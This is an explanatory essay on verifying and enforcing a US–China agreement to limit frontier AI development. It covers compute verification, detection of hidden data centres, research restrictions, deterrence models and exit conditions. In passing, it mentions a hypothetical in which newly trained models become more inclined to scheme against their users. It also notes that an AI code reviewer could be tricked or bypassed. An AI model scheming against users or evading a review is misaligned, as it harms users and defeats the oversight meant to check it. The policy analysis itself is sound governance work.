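Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They think some of it could come sooner:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Design, build and install verification equipment outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months |
| A "crash program" for a small number of key data centres | About one year |
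| More robust verification that covers more chips | One to three years of intense effort |
| New functions inside AI chips | Several years, until enough new chips are in use |

The report dates from July 2025, but its time estimates count from the start of a serious effort. It doesn't estimate the system's total cost, and it lists the cost of the network version as an open question. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training that works well across scattered data centres. Those assumptions make its optimistic estimates more credible, but nobody has built such a system yet.

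The neutral data centre is the biggest uncertainty. It would hold some of the most valuable secrets of two rival powers, and the report says no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. Harack and colleagues admit it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build such a facility. They also note that work on verification for the INF Treaty started years before the treaty was signed.

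*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, reports that some research and development on verification is under way. It calls for a funded team that would try to break verification systems and publish the results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in more spending on this field, but it is sensible to require independent attempts to defeat a system before two governments rely on it for their security.

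### Finding the chips that nobody declared

All of these methods fail if the forbidden training happens in an undeclared data centre. The owner of a declared data centre can show that it follows the rules by letting inspectors in, but it is harder for a country to show that it has no undeclared ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a hidden site can get before the search stops working. They define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as facility size, at which a policy stops being effective. The table follows their main example, which is about detection. The last two columns again assume that chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed.

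| H100-equivalents | Power | What a search could look for | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital | 1 month | 40 years |
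| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive from outside | 10 months | 400 years |

Satellites become unreliable at detecting data centres with fewer than around 10,000 chips. A site of that size needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres but must remove 10 MW of heat, usually with cooling towers or large chillers. A small building with that much cooling stands out, since just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres in the United States have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. One analyst's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW.

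The number of places to search also grows as smaller data centres are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, an electricity company would also have to tell a data centre apart from millions of ordinary businesses.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on a single study that used public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially with help from informants.

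Production records also limit how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, though it attributes about 1.1 million of them to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks, but it would be hard to hide so many chips together. If all new chips went to monitored sites, the hidden stock couldn't grow.

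A lower limit on training makes verification depend much more on people, because a site that satellites miss can break it sooner. If an agreement bans only training runs larger than that of Grok 4, a site just too small for satellites to find would need about four years to break the limit. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site would need three days. The smallest clusters that the draft covers have just over 16 H100s and are far too small for satellites to find, so the search would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work.

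The search gets harder as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a project that requires 100,000 chips today will need only 10,000 in about two years. Limits on research could slow this progress, though research is harder to inspect than hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out gaming chips and other general-purpose processors, and the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

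### How certain a government has to be

Arms control treaties don't usually require perfect verification. Testifying about the INF Treaty in 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's layers of checks were effective.

Suppose a verification system works perfectly on 80% of a rival's chips but misses the other 20%. Harack and colleagues say that how much this should worry a government depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the rival has 5 million H100s, the million chips the system misses could train a frontier model in weeks, so missing 20% is too much under almost any limit on training.

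The danger from a missing 1%, or 50,000 chips, is harder to judge because it depends on the agreement. These chips would need about ten months to repeat Grok 4's training. Under a pacing agreement, a hidden project using them would probably stay behind, because legal projects with far more chips would keep advancing. Under a moratorium, the legal projects would stop advancing, so the hidden one could eventually overtake them. The 50,000 chips could complete a training run large enough to be forbidden under the MIRI draft in about 14 hours. Even a small percentage can be many chips because the total is so large. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, 98.5% of chips are tracked, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5% of today's world total would be about 300,000 chips.

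The usefulness of the missing chips also depends on whether they are in one place. If training needs fast connections, a thousand scattered groups of 50 chips are less useful than one cluster of 50,000. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work with little loss. If they are right, a government can't ignore the small groups.

Checks may deter cheating even if they are far from certain to detect it. In the toy example of a race between two countries, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded about 44%. If three independent methods each had only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them found it. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a small site is harder to find by all three: satellite images, power use and informants.

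Finally, a government may know about a violation but be unable to prove it. It may lose its source if it publishes what a spy or an intercepted message revealed, but other countries may not believe an accusation without that evidence. This is an argument for challenge inspections, because the government could use its intelligence to direct inspectors to the right place, and they could collect evidence that everyone is allowed to see.

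## Could limits on AI research be checked too?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap because it lets labs train equally capable models with less compute. A dangerous model may eventually fit under the cap, forcing governments to lower it, or fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett, who worked on the MIRI draft, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

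### How quickly training gets cheaper

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

The table shows what different rates would mean for the MIRI draft. The second column gives the time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows, could match Grok 4. The third gives the time for a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval and takes about a week on 16 H100s.

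| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 years | 16 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 50-fold | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6-fold a year, but that estimate holds the data and model size fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about ninefold for the models with the best algorithms, with a range from 3 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. This rate is probably the most relevant to a hidden project trying to copy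 a known model.

All these rates come from years in which labs could experiment freely, and an agreement would presumably slow progress. But progress may have sped up since then. OpenAI has published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

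Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this isn't a sevenfold jump in efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare compute.

### Does the progress depend on large experiments?

If better methods help only in huge training runs, a compute cap also slows algorithmic progress, and a small hidden laboratory is less of a worry.

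The main evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gap came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. In an example from Epoch AI, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

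Epoch AI also explains that this doesn't settle the matter, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate for 10²³ extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes a large part of the progress to better data. A strong model can provide such data by teaching a weaker one. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If Millidge is right, limits on research would have to cover data as well as algorithms.

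Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how fast algorithms could improve if compute stayed constant. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. Even in a made-up example with a year between models, correcting for the growth in compute only lowers the gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. But the MIRI draft would go beyond holding compute constant and cut training runs to a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4, a scale at which the scale-dependent methods save less.

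Experiments need compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. In that model, taking away 90% of a company's research compute would slow its progress by about 65% if it kept the same researchers. Even so, at the tenfold rate, the compute needed would fall by more than half each year.

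### Whom and what inspectors would watch

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check limits on research. "Restricted research" here means anything an agreement prohibits, either because it makes AI more capable or because it would undermine verification, as better methods for training across scattered sites would. Scher deliberately doesn't specify exactly which research should be prohibited.

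The paper considers three kinds of violator:

- A government could run a secret project with good security and hidden data centres.
- A known AI company could break the rules, although such companies generally obey the law.
- Academics or other researchers with few resources could carry on for ideological reasons. They would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

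Small experiments are practically impossible to find. Scher cites a study that found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. That is under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips.

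People are easier to track. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. Scher also informally expects a ban to cut the total research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors don't want to break the law.

The paper lists 28 methods. Eight are for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for declared chips and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. The table covers the more important ones.

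| Method | Main weakness | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Somebody inside has to come forward | Easy to introduce |
| Intelligence gathering | Research leaves few physical traces | Easy to introduce |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | People can lie, and polygraphs are unreliable | Easy to introduce |
| Signed statements from several employees | Wouldn't stop a highly competent violator | Easy to introduce |
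| AI review of a company's code | The reviewing AI could be tricked, or a company could bypass it | Existing tools need adapting |
| Review of training runs for new methods | Misses training at hidden sites | Needs development |
| Monitoring what AI models are working on | Users can disguise the work, and nearly all chips need monitoring | Companies do it, but can't yet prove it to outsiders |
| Letting chips run only approved models | Nobody can rule out that a model is able to do restricted research | Needs development |

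Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for finding covert projects, and in automated reviews for checking declared companies. An automated review could report that a piece of code looks forbidden, without showing the code to a human inspector.

Reviewing training runs is also promising. Someone who discovers a better method on a few hidden chips will usually want a large cluster to make the most of it, so the discovery is much less useful if inspectors check all training on large clusters for unfamiliar methods. This works only while the new method still needs a large cluster.

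Other methods give weaker evidence. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but a surprising score would only be a reason to investigate further. They could also require companies to register research plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental violations.

Scher remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify research limits overall. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need chips but very few people who might reveal it. AI systems may be able to do this soon. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is AI doubling the overall pace of progress.

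### Keeping research secret

Besides catching forbidden research, governments would have to decide who may see the research that remains legal. Two opposite answers came up in July 2026, in the online discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A*.

One commenter wanted to restrict publication. Only researchers with a security clearance would have access to advanced AI knowledge, and passing it on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. The commenter mainly argued that AI has advanced because researchers gave their discoveries away. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The proposal is meant to slow the whole field by stopping this exchange.

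The US has restricted the spread of technical knowledge before, through nuclear secrecy and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security. AI research would be harder to keep secret, though. Scher notes that the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that people can easily carry from one company to another.

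Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and the arguments that a system is safe. He was still open to them if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit this harm. The commenter, who thinks further progress at the major labs would almost certainly end in disaster, saw public understanding as useful mainly because it might lead people to demand a halt.

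### Making research public

Plan A does almost the opposite, with a rule of "total research transparency." Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses the rule in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customer data.

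Cotra argues that full transparency would make it easier to write rules and to check whether companies follow them. METR currently has to justify each question to a company in advance, so it can't easily discover problems it hasn't thought of. With full transparency, thousands of outsiders could look for problems themselves. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful, because they know what to look for and have a reason to report it.

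Transparency might also slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can copy. But this effect could easily be too weak. Critics in the discussion pointed out that the first company to use a method still gets a head start, and that the chance to publish attracts researchers. According to one comment, a Plan A author conceded on a podcast that the slowdown must come mainly from regulation.

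Cotra writes that with that much transparency, companies would lose most of their valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Cotra expects that the world will probably have to settle for more limited transparency through outside auditors. Even these audits may expose information that helps competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers speed up.

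### What if someone finds a much better method?

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train models with a thousandth of the compute. A model like Grok 4 would then take 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, half the limit in the MIRI draft. A hundred H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could do that in about two months, in a building that looks like any other from outside.

If research is secret and the discovery happens in a monitored lab, American and Chinese inspectors learn about it, but criminals and other countries don't, at least until someone leaks it. The two governments could quickly agree to ban the method. But each would now know how to build something very powerful on a small hidden cluster, and neither could be sure the other wasn't doing so. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion asked why the deal would survive this. It would require each government to fear the technology enough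 to refrain from building it, even if it thought its rival might be cheating undetected. The commenter who proposed secrecy had no real solution and still saw a 95% chance of extinction within three years, but favored secrecy because it would delay the discovery.

If research is public, outsiders may notice the early experiments and object before the method works. If they don't, everyone learns the method at once. Governments could ban its use in large data centres, but they couldn't enforce a ban on clusters they can't find. One critic also worried that people would use new techniques to make existing downloadable models dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that Plan A suppresses algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, so a breakthrough would arrive when there are far more chips to exploit it.

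Transparency looks better for a tenfold improvement, because everyone would see that the cap had to come down and no one would have a secret lead. Neither design keeps the agreement safe after a thousandfold improvement, but secrecy at least limits how many people can use the method. The dispute about scale affects how much to worry about this extreme case. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes less than 10% of past gains to innovations that help equally at every scale. That makes a sudden breakthrough on a few chips seem less likely, though an average over past innovations can't rule one out.

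### Drawing the line

Both designs need a rule about which research is too dangerous. One commenter doubted that governments could apply such a rule, and imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper on a new training dataset, supposedly meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. The Indian regulator approves it. Some academics feel that the model has also become smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American safety institute has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. Months later, signs appear that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their users, and the president has to persuade other world leaders to undo it.

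The commenter guessed that such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather have governments control chips and factories, which are physical objects. The guess isn't based on data, but the story shows how transparency can fail even when nobody hides very much, because somebody still has to recognise that a result matters and act on it quickly.

Vague limits on research are more dangerous under secrecy rules, because researchers could go to prison for breaking them. Scher warns that governments could misuse research controls for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Scientists would also be unable to openly discuss methods that might help with medicine or AI safety.

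Governments could avoid some of these arguments by limiting results instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which is equivalent to pretraining loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures even though they help its competitors. A limit on perplexity wouldn't loosen as training became more efficient, and companies could report their scores without revealing how they achieved them.

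A limit based on perplexity would be crude, however. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how each model splits up text. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its perplexity, so they would still depend on informants and intelligence agencies to find undeclared models.

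## What would happen if a party cheated?

Suppose American analysts spot an undeclared building in China with enough cooling equipment for 10,000 AI chips. It could be a covert project, a commercial data centre that somebody forgot to register, or a factory. Washington has to find out which it is and, if China has cheated, persuade other countries of that and respond in a way that leaves China worse off than if it had complied. Researchers have worked much more on finding violations than on responding to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for instance, excludes enforcement from its scope.

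### From suspicion to penalty

The treaty draft that MIRI published with *If Anyone Builds It* has the most detailed procedure. In this example it would go roughly like this:

1. **Evidence.** The United States gathers satellite images and other intelligence, or a whistleblower contacts the treaty's agency. Members have to offer whistleblowers asylum.
2. **Consultation.** The United States notifies China and the agency. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building.
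3. **Challenge inspection.** If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the 15-member council for an inspection, which needs a majority. China then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.
4. **Judgement.** The council decides, again by majority, whether China broke the treaty.
5. **Penalty.** The council can impose extra monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

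Consultation and access can take six days, not counting the time the council needs to vote. China could also delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors, since both countries have to approve the team. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the council raises the limit, and a few months of false leads could use those up.

Oddly, the draft requires more approval to inspect a building than to bomb it. A majority of the council must approve an inspection, but in an emergency a single member with "credible evidence" of an ASI project may take Protective Actions by itself, and the council reviews them only afterwards.

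The later draft by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China block inspections of themselves, but it requires its technical body to give both governments everything it learns. Each government would then have plenty of evidence, but they might never agree on whether a party had cheated. Copying the nuclear system wouldn't help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

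In Plan A, no council gives a verdict. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments won't sign an agreement that exposes their economies to a rival without knowing how they would settle disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a deal with so little structure would be better than no deal. The critic's objection about getting governments to sign is reasonable, but the critic also concedes that neither country is likely to accept a procedure in which the other, or a third country, has the deciding vote.

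*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests steps short of full punishment, which include requesting clarification, investigating one issue, applying more intrusive checks in one place, temporarily pausing a computing cluster, and imposing partial penalties. It adds that blame can be hard to assign, because a customer might have broken the rules without the data centre's owner knowing, or a company without its government knowing. An agreement could require host governments to report violations on their own territory, and a government that stayed silent about an obvious violation would look complicit.

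### What the other side could do

| Response | Is the threat credible? | Is it proportionate? | How could it escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume AI development | Yes, if racing looks better than falling behind | Only for a serious violation, since it ends the restraint | Into the race that the agreement was meant to prevent |
| Trade and chip sanctions | More against small states than against the United States or China | Yes, because governments can adjust them | Into a trade war |
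| Disable or destroy compute | Doubtful if the punisher would lose its own | For one cluster, yes; for a whole country's, only in an extreme case | Into retaliation against the punisher's compute, or worse |
| Military force | Doubtful between nuclear powers | Only to prevent a catastrophe | Into war |

A country can resume AI development without anyone's permission. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which special chips show whether each country is complying but don't force it to comply. Countries would comply because they expect the others to retaliate against any violation, probably by abandoning the rules too.

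Sanctions are easier to adjust, but they are slow. A hidden site that already has 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in three days. Sanctions could still deter a government from cheating or make it harder to build the next site.

Barnett worries that leaders may be unwilling to commit to using force, which would weaken deterrence. But Barnett also argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be frightened enough to enforce the agreement. That may be true of the leaders who sign it, but their successors might be less afraid.

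*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that force could deter a state from seeking dominance through AI even without a treaty, because the state would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To limit escalation, it recommends clear escalation ladders and data centres far from cities. MIRI's book draft would require the attacker to publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and would forbid it to annex territory. The draft also includes a promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States keeping that promise after a strike on its own soil.

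### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres but restricts how they use them, so if the deal broke down, they could race much faster than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster, using the AI Futures Project's figures. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The six days for consultation and access in MIRI's procedure would take up almost half the time available in 2033 and would be far too long in 2040.

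The AI Futures Project's answer is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo explains two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and would use both:

- New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips a code from the United States.
- The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada. Each could then seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory.

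If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose what they had built since signing and return roughly to where they started. Kokotajlo wants whoever ends the deal to suffer a large loss, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff dispute.

A kill switch in new chips wouldn't stop a covert project that runs on old or smuggled ones. Destroying the declared data centres would punish the cheater, but the covert project could continue. Kokotajlo expects about 1% of useful compute to remain outside the large data centres, too little to be much of a threat within a couple of years.

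Forethought mainly worries that governments wouldn't carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence could here stop the victim from punishing the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and race. Destroying the American data centres might even weaken China's position, because in the scenario's 2040 China has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only about a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive.

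The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, because a cheater could use them to rebuild quickly. Forethought thinks this could mean destroying most of the physical economy. One fix it suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone had checked it.

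Kokotajlo accepts that governments might be "too chicken" to act if the danger seemed moderate, for example if a new American president let companies go ahead after real progress on alignment. He thinks this would still be safer than today's race, because other countries would have had years to study the risk and would act if they were frightened enough. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI could trigger the destruction just to get ahead.

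### Gan's model of the time left to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) studies the simplest threat, resuming development. Gan's model has a leader and a follower. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns.

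The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

In a simplified version with a constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

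Now suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
2. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
3. If one cheats, the monitoring may expose it in time for the other to respond. For a cheating follower, that means before it overtakes the paused leader.
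4. The country that finds out decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 point and full control of the technology is worth another 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both parties pause, 20% if one develops the technology and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a party's score, and developing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, they share control equally and each scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both develop, each scores 1. If one cheats and the other keeps pausing, the cheater scores 3.2 and the other scores 0.6.

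The threat to restart is credible because the victim gets a payoff of 1 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. A cheater therefore gets 1 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. That chance is enough to deter a country that compares these payoffs, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

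Cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In symbols, the condition is

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η, with ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

C, R and T are the scores for cooperating, racing, and cheating when the other side doesn't respond. The response window w is the number of months in which the other side can still respond usefully, and η is the cost of monitoring. If the countries differ, the left side uses the values for the country that is harder to deter, and the right side uses those for the country willing to pay less for monitoring. In the example, ξ is 0.383, the gain from cooperating is 1.5 and η is 27, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

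During the pause, the capability gap between leader and follower stays the same, but chips keep accumulating. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute, so it closes the gap in less time. Monitors then have to find violations faster, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
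| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still detect enough cheating to deter it, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

### What month 18.9 depends on

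Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and changing them moves the date a lot:

| Assumption in the example | Alternative | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring costs 27 per unit | Half as much | Month 31.8, close to the end of the pause |
| | Twice as much | It never starts |
| The victim can restart at once | Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every six months | Every three months | Month 10.9 |
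| The follower always has 12 months to answer a cheating leader | This time shrinks as compute grows | Month 12.4 |
| Both would share control equally after a race | The leader would get 55% | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has much less compute | Equal compute, still six months behind | It never starts |
| Each country does its own safety research | The follower matches the leader's, and inspectors check it | Month 25.5 |

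Other assumptions are harder to vary. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan has no evidence for the values of survival and control. Gan also assumes that findings are always true and public, that governments don't renegotiate, and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. The last assumption matters a lot because, in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would be overtaken but would still reach the final level of AI first.

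The more solid part of the result seems to be that a stable lead can hide a shrinking response time. The response time shrinks because compute grows, which suggests that a cap on chip production would slow the decline. The result does not forecast how long a treaty would last.

In the model, fear of AI can also weaken enforcement. Gan tries a version with the simulation's much higher risks of catastrophe, 80% in a race and 2.3% with a full pause. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. After 6.1 months, safety research has made racing safe enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. Barnett's argument that frightened leaders will enforce an agreement therefore applies better to sabotage or force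 than to a threat to resume development.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

Deterrence also requires governments to agree that something has happened. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be an unusual power bill or a research result that experts interpret differently. Arnold (2025) raises this difficulty for the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

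Even a good test can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 5% of suspicious sites are violating the agreement, and a test flags 90% of those sites and 5% of the innocent ones. A flagged site then has only about a 49% chance of being in violation.

An official who takes that warning seriously may have to recommend a confrontation, sanctions or the loss of the country's own data centres. Attributing the warning to an accounting error and waiting for more evidence is much easier, and would be right about half the time. Regulators in the accused country have another reason to accept an innocent explanation if the project belongs to one of their leading companies. OpenAI likewise left open at first whether its July 2026 breach was "critical".

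Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team's "number one concern" about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Plan A's research transparency would let rival companies object, but rivals have a reason to exaggerate, so officials would still have to decide whom to believe.

Smaller steps make it easier to act under this kind of doubt. A 49% chance of a violation is a good reason to demand an inspection, though not to destroy an economy, and the country's response to the demand is further evidence. If violators refuse inspections 80% of the time and innocent countries 10%, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 49% to about 88%. However, the MIRI draft with the two-country council allows countries to refuse, so innocent ones might do it more often to protect their secrets. If they refused half the time, a refusal would raise the chance to only about 60%.

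## When would the limits end?

A government that expects large benefits from AI will hesitate to accept a limit with no way to end it, while one that fears AI will hesitate to accept a limit that its rival can end at will. An agreement therefore has to specify how development resumes as well as how it stops. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed eight older arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none of them defines the point at which its purpose is achieved and it can end. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

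Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting their ban. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over years and a consensus that their methods work on ASI. The world might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build ASI. These conditions appear only in the commentary, and the draft agreement has unlimited duration.

Finke wants four things from a condition for loosening the limits:

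- **Accuracy:** it should be met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies work hard to meet it on paper.
- **Sovereignty:** it should leave governments enough freedom that they would rather stay in than break the rules.
- **Verifiability:** the parties should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- **Precedent:** governments trust what has worked before.

Finke also ranks them in that order of importance, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. For example, everyone can agree on whether a date has passed, but the date has nothing to do with safety. Ending the limits when someone solves alignment would be much more accurate, but governments could argue for years about whether anyone had.

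### A fixed date

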